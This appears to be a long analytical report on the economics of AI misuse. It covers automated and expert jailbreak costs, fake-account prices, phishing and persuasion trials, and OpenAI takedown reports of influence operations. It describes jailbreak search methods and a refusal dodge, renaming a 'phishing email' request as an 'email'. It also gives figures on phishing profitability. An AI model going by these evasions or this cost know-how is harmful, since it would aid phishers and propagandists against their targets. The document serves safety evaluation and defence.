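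The hours experts take to break a model can also support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. In May it published an example safety case by Clymer and colleagues that compares testers' hours with the time attackers might be willing to spend. But a few tests by highly skilled people give a rough estimate at best, because two testers could take very different times to break the same model, and a lucky idea could cut the time from seven hours to one.

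### Could AI replace the experts?

If software could find jailbreaks on its own, attackers would pay for computation and queries instead of expert hours, and the cost might fall quickly. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested how far this automation has progressed in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 candidate attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more combinations by hand. The researchers counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one or more of five areas, which covered weapons of mass harm and cyberattacks.

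They also estimated the cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gives the lower limit on this cost for the two strongest models.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
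| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates worked, against 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. But this efficiency mattered little because failures were so cheap. The random search on Grok cost $58, less than one hour of an expert's time at $100. The expert's attacks also succeeded in much the same areas as the random ones. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise helped exploit weaknesses that random search had already found, but did not uncover different ones.

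An attacker with $58 couldn't necessarily do the same, because FAR.AI's experts built the toolkit. Timm and colleagues warn that their prices assume access to it and are useful mainly for comparing models. But a toolkit only has to be built once, and if somebody shares it, later attackers need much less skill.

For the strongest models, neither the program nor the expert succeeded. Timm and colleagues chose not to test attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so other methods may cost less than $14,000. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star also reports that an unnamed model refused to give the institute's red team a dangerous recipe, but gave it after the team used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts. Software can therefore already do part of the experts' work,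 even against strong defences, though experts designed both methods.

Falling token prices may help such attackers less than they seem to. To find a jailbreak in a closed model, an attacker has to send it prompts at the price its developer charges, and Zhu found that prices of existing models fell by only 7% a year. Any model that helps write the prompts can get cheaper much faster. Automation probably also makes an attacker easier to notice, since thousands of similar prompts stand out more than a few careful ones. If companies respond by closing accounts, an attacker who automates needs less skill but spends more on accounts.

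Developers can run the same kind of search before release. Timm and colleagues suggest scaling theirs up to millions of prompts to collect training data for safeguards. If developers do this, the weaknesses that are easiest to find should disappear first, leaving those that take more effort. In the meantime, testers who report expert hours should also report which automated tools the experts had, because a model that takes seven hours to break without such tools could take much less time with them.

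### What fake accounts cost

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, second draft, 2025), also say that misuse risk depends partly on attackers' "motivations, resources, and constraints". According to the draft, developers may be unable to simulate the time and expertise that a real attacker has, and few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real conditions. The draft also notes that many harms require physical equipment or a means of distribution as well as a model's answer.

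An influence operation needs accounts to distribute its content, and these have a market price. Most online platforms text a code to new users to confirm their phone numbers. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell access to these codes, which lets buyers open many accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the vendors' daily prices for more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the study behind the index, covers 197 countries.

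The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column of the table below compares them with the cost of generating 40-token posts with GPT-6 Luna, not counting instructions.

| Country | Price of one verification | Posts Luna could write for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | 4,000 |
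| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 5,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | 13,000 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 162,000 |
| Japan | $4.93 | about 250,000 |

Even the cheapest account costs as much as generating thousands of posts, and cheaper tokens don't lower its price. That price depends mainly on the cost of SIM cards and whether buyers have to show identification. Prices also vary by platform, with global averages of $0.08 for Meta, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

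A working account costs more than the list price because many verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. If a buyer pays the US average of $0.26 whether or not the code works, a working account costs about $1.24 at a 21% success rate and at most $0.29 at over 90%. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Platforms block many cheap virtual numbers, while numbers from physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers. A platform can therefore make a working account several times more expensive by improving its checks, even if the list price stays the same.

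These are mostly prices for accounts on social media and shopping sites, but an AI company that asks new users only for a phone number probably gets little more protection than those sites do. In the earlier example, where 5% of attempts led to a ban and the model refused 99% of requests, each harmful answer would cost about 51 cents if an account cost 10 cents, and about $25 at Japan's average price. A phone check may therefore deter a comment spammer in one country but not in another, unless the spammer can use a foreign number.

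On many platforms, an influence operation can easily use accounts registered abroad. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, notes that an account registered in Russia can post about American elections on Facebook without most users noticing. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show a phone number, which reveals the country, so an operation needs local accounts. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of accounts from the country holding the vote rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They think influence operations caused the extra demand, which fits the pattern, although legitimate campaigners and ordinary fraudsters might also buy more accounts before an election.

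Buyers can also get finished comments. A 2022 study found that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical post, or roughly 5 cents each. That is about a ninth of the average Musser estimated for a human-written post and slightly below the bottom of his range. The low price predates the spread of cheap language models, which suggests that the crudest comments never had much labour cost for AI to save.

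Governments can raise the price of accounts in ways that AI companies can't. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, and the Cambridge researchers say their index can track its effect once the law is in force. By September 2025 a Russian ban on registering accounts for other people had led vendors to stop selling verifications with Russian numbers, but vendors operating from Russia went on selling numbers from other countries.

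## Studies of what each extra message achieves

A stock of generated posts and the accounts to publish them do no harm until somebody reads one and reacts to it. The number of leaked answers is therefore only the first factor in a chain:

harm = M × s × e

Refusals affect only M, the number of harmful messages an attacker sends. The other terms are s, the chance that somebody sees a given message, and e, the chance that seeing it has the intended effect.

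Suppose an operation posts 10,000 comments. If each has a 10% chance of being seen, and one viewer in 1,000 changes their mind, the operation changes about one mind. The table shows what could happen if cheap AI raised its output a thousandfold, to ten million comments. All the numbers are invented.

| After a thousandfold rise in output | Chance seen, s | Chance of effect, e | Minds changed |
|---|---|---|---|
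| Both chances hold | 10% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Views keep pace, but each works a tenth as well | 10% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Total views grow with the square root of output | 0.32% | 0.1% | 32 |
| Total views stay the same | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1 |

Harm rises a thousandfold only in the first row. More generally, if s shrinks in proportion to M^(−a) and e in proportion to M^(−b), harm grows as M^(1−a−b). Most trials with people measure e. The researchers usually deliver the message themselves to people who have agreed to take part, so s is close to 1 and the trial can't show how s changes with volume.

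### Phishing emails

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away passwords, and spear phishing tailors the email to its target. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities and randomly assigned them to groups of about 25, each sent a different kind of email. Of those sent ordinary spam, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those sent an email by human experts. The rate was also 54% for emails that an AI tool had researched, written and sent by itself, and 56% when a person could correct the tool's work first. The groups were so small that the trial could easily have missed a 20-point difference between the AI and the experts.

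The tool ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. A year earlier, in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), GPT-written emails got clicks from 30% to 44% of people, compared with 69% to 79% for emails built on an expert's rules. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the 2024 work and has the same click rates, so it adds no evidence about newer models.

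Most of the models that Heiding and colleagues tested declined to write a "phishing email", but the researchers got around this by asking for an "email" instead. No model refused to research a target. These models could therefore have had a high refusal rate on a test set of requests for "phishing emails" while still helping phishers. The researchers point out that a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

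They also estimated what an email earns:

expected revenue = payoff × chance of a click × chance that a click leads to a payoff

They took $136 as the payoff, from industry estimates. They found no credible figure for the last factor, so they used the median rate at which visits to legitimate websites turn into sales, 2.35%. On these figures, an AI-written email brings in $1.72 on average. It costs four cents for the AI and one cent for internet domains to send from, and takes a minute of somebody's time. Using Russian wages, they calculated that AI phishing earns $94.80 an hour more than an ordinary job, while the experts' emails, which take half an hour each, earn $2.00 an hour less.

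The study's main claim is that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Its closest estimate to that figure assumes the highest conversion rate, 7.9%, at which phishing with AI earns $338.60 an hour and phishing by the experts earns $6.10. In every other case the experts lose money, so a ratio would be meaningless. These profits leave out the cost of building the tool, about $16,120, which an attacker would recover after roughly 10,000 targets at the median conversion rate. They also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

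### A larger phishing trial

Far fewer people clicked in a trial that covered a whole German university. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, emailed 7,741 employees as part of the university's security training. Small open-weight models summarised what a web search found about each target and wrote the email, for about three cents per email. The models ran on the researchers' own hardware, so no AI company could have refused the requests. A senior researcher did the same job by hand for 100 other employees, taking seven minutes for each.

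| Trial | Generic email | AI-personalised | Written by people for the target or group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | about 4% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The first trial's participants had signed up for what they believed were targeted marketing emails, whereas the university's staff had not volunteered and knew that a phishing exercise was coming. The university trial also used weaker AI models. In both trials the emails reached the inbox more reliably than a criminal's might, because the 2024 team tested its control email against spam filters and the university agreed to let the later emails through. That may not have mattered much at the university, whose filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

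In a study by Czybik and colleagues, personalising emails less than doubled the click rate among people with public information online. About 600 of these people got generic emails, and their click rates averaged about 6%. The researchers report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but most of the people who got generic emails in that comparison had no public information online, and they may differ from those who do.

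If 10% of people click instead of 54%, the expected revenue per email falls from $1.72 to $0.32, and the attacker needs about 90,000 targets to recover the cost of the tool. At the lowest conversion rate that Heiding and colleagues considered, 0.6%, an email brings in $0.08 but costs $0.14 if it takes a minute of labour at Russian wages. Full automation removes the labour and cuts the cost to $0.05, so even these targets can yield a small profit.

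Better personalisation could raise e, but only if the details are right. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers judged emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The information given to GPT-4o had four levels of detail, ranging from the workplace alone to the workplace plus the person's duties, a colleague's name and a shared project. Each added level raised ratings of how convincing the email was by 2.4 points out of 100, and the odds that people said they would click by 28%. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The workers knew the emails were fake and had supplied the details themselves, so the results don't predict real clicks. But they fit an odd result from the university, where the people with the most public information about them clicked only about half as often as the others. The models had paraphrased the richer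 profiles more loosely, and those emails kept fewer concrete details.

Unlike a public post, an email goes to a particular person's inbox. A phisher who writes to ten times as many new people can expect nearly ten times as many to see the message, until filters start blocking the messages or the new targets run out. Email fraud is therefore closer to the first row of the table than propaganda is.

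### Conversations about politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured e for political argument in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the average conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side compared with a control group. That figure is an average shift in agreement, so it doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

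A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. These figures imply that the single messages still moved people by about seven points. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. Packing the conversation with factual claims helped most, although the most persuasive models and prompts also tended to be less accurate.

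They also trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose its most persuasive replies, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist who can do this doesn't need help from a frontier developer's model.

More recent models have been more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had been coached against it. In another experiment, people gave 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to AI than after talking to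 professional fundraisers.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 team contacted people again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The value of e for propaganda therefore depends heavily on when the vote takes place. Propagandists who want a lasting effect may have to reach the same people repeatedly, while a phisher needs to fool the victim only once.

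### The price of a stranger's attention

The participants in these experiments were paid. In the 2026 experiments the median political conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is a long time to expect an unpaid stranger online to stay. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) splits persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, which correspond to s and e.

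Two experiments with 10,417 people measured acceptance. In the first, a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. It was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and both kept more than half of their effect after five weeks. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three issues.

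Chen and colleagues then used simulations to add the cost of getting people's attention, and estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives $48 to $75 for the version of the study published in 2026. But campaigns can buy more advertising far more easily than they can get more people to talk to a chatbot.

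Almost none of that money is spent on tokens. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, so $48 to $74 per persuaded voter is roughly $6 to $10 for each person who has the conversation. The chatbot wrote under 300 words in a typical conversation, which GPT-6 Luna would generate for about 0.02 cents.

A more persuasive model would lower the cost per persuaded voter far more than cheaper tokens would, because doubling e halves that cost if the price of attention stays the same. Models are already becoming more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The 2025 finding that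 chatbots only match advertisements is therefore out of date, and the estimate of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter is probably too high for current models.

### A propaganda site that adopted AI

The experiments show what AI can do to willing participants, while a Russian-backed website called DCWeekly.org provides evidence of how a propagandist used it. The site's operators had started using a language model to produce articles before the BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023. The switch created a natural experiment, because researchers could compare articles from before and after it.

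Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Generative propaganda*. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, they examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site had doubled its output and covered a wider range of topics, while its articles stayed as persuasive as before. This is good evidence that e can stay constant when a propagandist switches to AI, at least when M doubles. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the whole increase, since the operators may have changed other things too.

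GPT-6 Luna could write all 23,000 articles, at 800 tokens each, for about $9. Even at 2023 prices, the cost of text probably didn't limit the site's growth. Persuasiveness per reader doesn't measure how many people read the articles, so the doubling of output doesn't show that harm doubled.

### Does demand limit misinformation?

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. People already have access to far more misinformation than they look at, so producing more need not lead them to consume more. In the formula, this means s falls about as fast as M rises, as in the last row of the table.

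The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* makes a similar case about quality and personalisation. It points out that more polished content may look less authentic, and that better text generators don't improve the systems that deliver messages to chosen people. Most recipients of a tailored message don't pay attention to it. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not occur. That is a fair test of the predictions for that year, but the models that now outperform campaign advertisements came later.

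The persuasion research supports the argument about attention more than you would expect from its headlines. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades them. Exposure can therefore matter more for mass persuasion than the quality of the argument.

One reply is that conversations differ from articles. Propagandists could always publish more text than people would read, but they could never afford a patient, well-informed person to argue with every voter. AI removes that labour cost. It doesn't make strangers want to talk to propagandists, but hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. An influence operation wouldn't need to attract these people if it could affect what the chatbots tell them. But it would usually have to get past the companies that run the chatbots,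 and those companies are much better placed to use that influence themselves.

Another reply is that AI can generate attention. A single operator could run thousands of fake accounts that reply to and share one another's posts, so that a fringe opinion looks popular and a platform's ranking system promotes it. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* describes a shift from operators who adjust their tactics by hand to automated systems that learn from the response. If this works, each new message would make the others more visible, so the exponent a in the formula would be negative and harm would grow faster than output.

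Some evidence suggests that propagandists are moving in this direction. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) describes a campaign linked to the Chinese government as unprecedented in scale and precision. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at the detection firm Alethea says that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell such services. This evidence concerns what operators can produce and how many of them there are, and doesn't establish that more people see or believe their messages. New operators may mostly compete with the old ones for the same readers.

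Simon, Altay and Mercier still have the stronger argument about public posts and articles, because nobody has measured a rise in attention to match the rise in output. Their argument applies much less to emails and private messages, which don't compete for a place in a public feed. A developer would learn more about propaganda by finding out who saw the posts that got past its model's refusals than by measuring the refusal rate more precisely. For phishing, the number of emails that got past refusals is already a rough guide to the number of victims.

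## What takedown reports show about volume and reach

OpenAI's investigators can see what the people behind an influence operation asked ChatGPT to write, and they can often find that text online with its view counts. This makes their takedown reports one of the few public sources on both output and reach, which correspond roughly to M and s in the formula for harm. The investigators usually rate each operation on the Breakout Scale.

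### The Breakout Scale

The scale comes from Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution. An analyst rates an operation by asking whether its content spread beyond one platform and whether it spread beyond one community. From Category 4 upwards, the rating depends on whether journalists, prominent people or policymakers picked up the content.

| Category | How far the content got |
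|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplified it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplified it |
| 6 | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or it called for violence |

An operation's rating on the Breakout Scale doesn't depend on whether it changed anyone's mind. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents this as the scale's advantage, since analysts don't have to measure how the targets' behaviour changed. Nimmo points out that even the people running an operation find its impact hard to measure, and that the researchers who expose it often don't know what it was meant to achieve. The persuasion trials could measure opinions because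 their researchers decided who got which message and questioned everyone afterwards. Nobody can do that for an operation that comes to light after months of posting, so Nimmo used only evidence that other people can observe and check from the moment the content appears.

The rating depends on the furthest point that any of the content reached, not on the number of posts or the number of people who saw them. A single article in a national newspaper lifts the whole operation to Category 4, even if ten thousand ignored posts had not raised its rating. A post that 150,000 people see on X can belong to a Category 3 operation, while an article with 500 readers on a regional news site is enough for Category 4. Read literally, the scale also puts an operation that calls for violence in Category 6, the top category, even if nobody sees the call.

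Nimmo also co-wrote OpenAI's October 2025 takedown report, so he has helped to apply the scale he designed. That should make the ratings more consistent, but it doesn't make them independent.

### Seven posts from one prompt

The most useful evidence about volume comes from an operation that OpenAI named "Fish Food" and described in its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users mostly wrote prompts in Russian and asked for social media posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Rybar's own accounts published some of these posts. Others appeared on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to Rybar, and OpenAI couldn't establish how the text reached them.

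The main user once got seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and was posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and was posted by an account with 827 followers.

The same model wrote all six tweets from the same instructions, so differences in the writing are unlikely to explain a 2,600-fold gap in views. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers and also got more views per follower, one for every four followers against one for every 15. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the fact that AI wrote the tweets. The comparison is small, the tweets weren't identical and nobody assigned them to accounts at random, but it is a rare case in which the source of the text stayed the same and the audience varied.

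A refusal rate would count those seven tweets equally. If the model had refused to write six of them, the distributor could still have posted the seventh from the account with 600,000 followers and kept the largest audience. Refusals reduce reach in proportion only if they are as likely to block posts with large audiences as posts with small ones. An operator who can choose which account posts what will use the accounts with the most followers first, so refusals will mainly remove posts with small audiences.

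OpenAI put Fish Food at the top of Category 3 because its posts spread widely on social media but mainstream outlets didn't amplify them. The main user also asked ChatGPT for help with sales pitches for interference campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious campaign had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign of the on-the-ground activity the pitches described. At GPT-6 Luna's price, $600,000 would pay for 30 billion posts of 40 tokens each. But the pitches included local agents, large events and paid articles in French-language media, and cheaper tokens don't lower the price of those.

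### Videos with the same followers and very different views

An account's follower count only partly explains how many people see its posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes "Stop News", a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write articles and scripts for short videos about Africa. It made the videos with other companies' tools, and in them an AI-generated newsreader praised Russia. The operation's TikTok channel had about 1,900 followers and 56 videos. One video had 63,300 views and another had 87, a 700-fold difference. TikTok's recommendations probably account for much of that difference, since TikTok shows videos to many people who don't follow the account.

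This is the best evidence in OpenAI's reports that posting more videos might help an operator reach more people. If each video's success is mostly luck, more videos mean more chances at a hit. A second Stop News channel, on YouTube, had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, or about 5,100 each. If that average held, 500 videos would get about 2.5 million views, and harm would grow in proportion to output. Nobody knows whether it would hold. YouTube might recommend each video less, or the same viewers might see more of them. OpenAI also found no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

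View counts can also be fake. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes an operation called "Sneer Review" that had two TikTok videos with a combined 25,000 likes and a main X account that typically got about 10,000 views per tweet. But the operators had used ChatGPT to write many of the comments under their own posts. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3 on the assumption that the engagement was real, and said it would lower the rating if most of it proved fake. Easily generated replies can therefore make an operation seem to have more reach, because they look like a response from the public.

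In 2024 OpenAI rated Stop News Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category 2. Anyone could check the evidence for the original rating, as Nimmo intended, but it took outside researchers to find the error.

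### Comments by the thousand

The operations closest to the usual fear about cheap AI, a flood of machine-written comments, got some of the lowest ratings. In "High Five", ChatGPT accounts connected to a marketing company in the Philippines generated comments of up to ten words that praised President Marcos or attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte, and the operation posted at least thousands of them on TikTok and Facebook. The comments OpenAI found got single-digit likes, replies or shares at most, and most got none. OpenAI rated the operation Category 2.

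The operators said in their prompts that they wanted to flood the comment sections. They had several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments under one news report on Facebook. If they supplied 500, that was about 2%. Matching the other 22,500 would take about 300,000 tokens, which would cost 15 cents with GPT-6 Luna. If each account posted ten comments, it would also take 2,250 accounts, which would cost about $180 at the average price of a phone verification for Meta's platforms. That isn't much for a marketing company, even with a few replacements for banned accounts, so money may not be what kept High Five small. The people running it may have had little reason to do more, if a client was paying for activity and not for results.

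"Nine—emdash Line", an operation that probably came from China, also reached only Category 2 despite what OpenAI describes as a large volume of comments. Its topics included the South China Sea and Hong Kong activists. Often only its own accounts replied to its posts or shared them.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more clusters of accounts. The "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts probably belonged to a social media team at a Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. Their users asked for comments and images, in the voices of ordinary Americans, that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and for code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms. Users in the "Tech and Tariffs" cluster generated cartoons and comments against American trade and technology policy, often specifying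 how many comments they wanted and how short each should be. One user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

OpenAI placed the Tech and Tariffs activity in Category 1 and found no evidence that it had spread beyond one platform. Most of the posts from both clusters that OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. Many of the X accounts in the network around Tech and Tariffs were new and had few or no followers. If nobody follows an account or shares its posts, even a hundredfold increase in output adds very little reach.

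These cases support but don't prove the argument of Simon, Altay and Mercier that more misinformation need not lead people to consume more of it. Comments may have effects that likes and replies don't measure. For example, a reader who scrolls past ten similar comments may come to think an opinion is common without doing anything that OpenAI could count.

### Articles placed in real outlets

Operations that got their articles into news outlets have earned higher ratings with much less text. OpenAI exposed one such operation, "No Bell", using a lead from Meta. A ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia generated long articles about African politics, following a manager's instructions and detailed edits. The operation is named after an article that proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

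Many of the articles carried the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found the byline on 53 articles online but no credible evidence that the person exists. The photograph used for Godsin had appeared years earlier on a Russian law student's profile. The operation did badly on Facebook, where one of its Pages had about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it and three others had almost none. OpenAI still rated the operation at the low end of Category 4 because African news sites had published the articles.

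"Trolling Stone", another operation in the same report, got the same rating for the same reason. Its operators, in countries as far apart as Pakistan and Uruguay, defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. Each fake account was supposed to post 20 times a day. Typical Facebook posts got single-digit engagement, but regional news outlets in Argentina appear to have run some of the operation's articles.

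OpenAI had therefore already rated two operations a 4 before its October 2026 report, which gave a 5 for the first time. The subheading on Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), a CyberScoop article, describes that report's ratings of 4 and 5 as the first time the company had reported high-impact campaigns.

The 4 went to "Bogus Bylines", which probably originated in Iran. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost 2 million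 followers on Facebook. The operators also produced batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. As with the tweets in Fish Food, the same people used the same model and got very different results depending on where the text appeared. Editors chose to publish the articles, which gave them an audience that the comments never had.

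A hundred articles in 15 months is fewer than seven a month, or about one a month for each invented journalist. At 1,500 tokens each, generating them all would cost about eight cents with GPT-6 Luna and $9 at GPT-4's 2023 price. If the model refused 99% of requests at random, the cost with Luna would rise to about $7.50, assuming the operators retried every refusal and paid full price for it. Neither the price of tokens nor a refusal rate of that kind would have affected an operation this small, but an editor could have stopped it by checking whether the journalists existed.

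The figure of almost 100 articles also overstates how many editors the operation fooled, because it includes articles that one outlet republished from another. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) identifies one of the outlets as the American site Daily Kos, where an invented author posted in a community section that anyone can join and that staff don't review before posts appear. Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and has since removed their author pages.

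OpenAI says that, across the 30 influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is plausible, but the ratings aren't evidence for it, because an operation earns a 4 by getting into mainstream media. Testing the pattern would require counting readers, and an article on a small news site may well have had fewer than the tweet with 150,000 views.

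### The operation that got furthest

The Russian operation "Dark Clark" was the first that OpenAI placed in Category 5. It ran across Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and relied on people far more than on AI. Its operators appear to have controlled a research platform, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader named Mia Clark. They recruited staff in Latin America who did research in good faith, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians. Johnson quotes OpenAI as finding that these employees produced most of the centre's original content.

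The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, though NPR reports that fake material was a minority of the work. Some of the forgeries spread widely. In one fake recording that circulated during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it.

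The Category 5 rating is based on a different forgery. The operators claimed to have emailed schools in Peru in the name of a regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish report on it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

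A person could have written that email in a few minutes without a language model. It travelled further than all of High Five's comments because it gave a politician something to react to. Assigning the upper categories also takes a lot of judgement. If the forged email caused a school to hold an event, that is arguably a "concrete action", which would put Dark Clark in Category 6. The rating reflects the forgery's success, so it is a poor measure of what the Social Research Center achieved with its many months of work.

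Refusal rates are a poor measure of misuse like Dark Clark's. The operators mostly wanted ChatGPT's help with paperwork, and a test set of harmful requests is unlikely to include many requests to tidy up a progress report. A model could refuse every request for propaganda in such a test and still do most of what the operators wanted. However, the model contributed little of the harm. The paperwork also exposed the operators, and Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught".

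A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August had a similar structure. It centred on the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that the operators used ChatGPT mostly for posts promoting the institute's website, and that its models didn't generate the site's articles. Reviewers checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, which takes even less effort than generating text. The site also used real scholars' names. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, it listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. OpenAI rated the operation a low Category 3.

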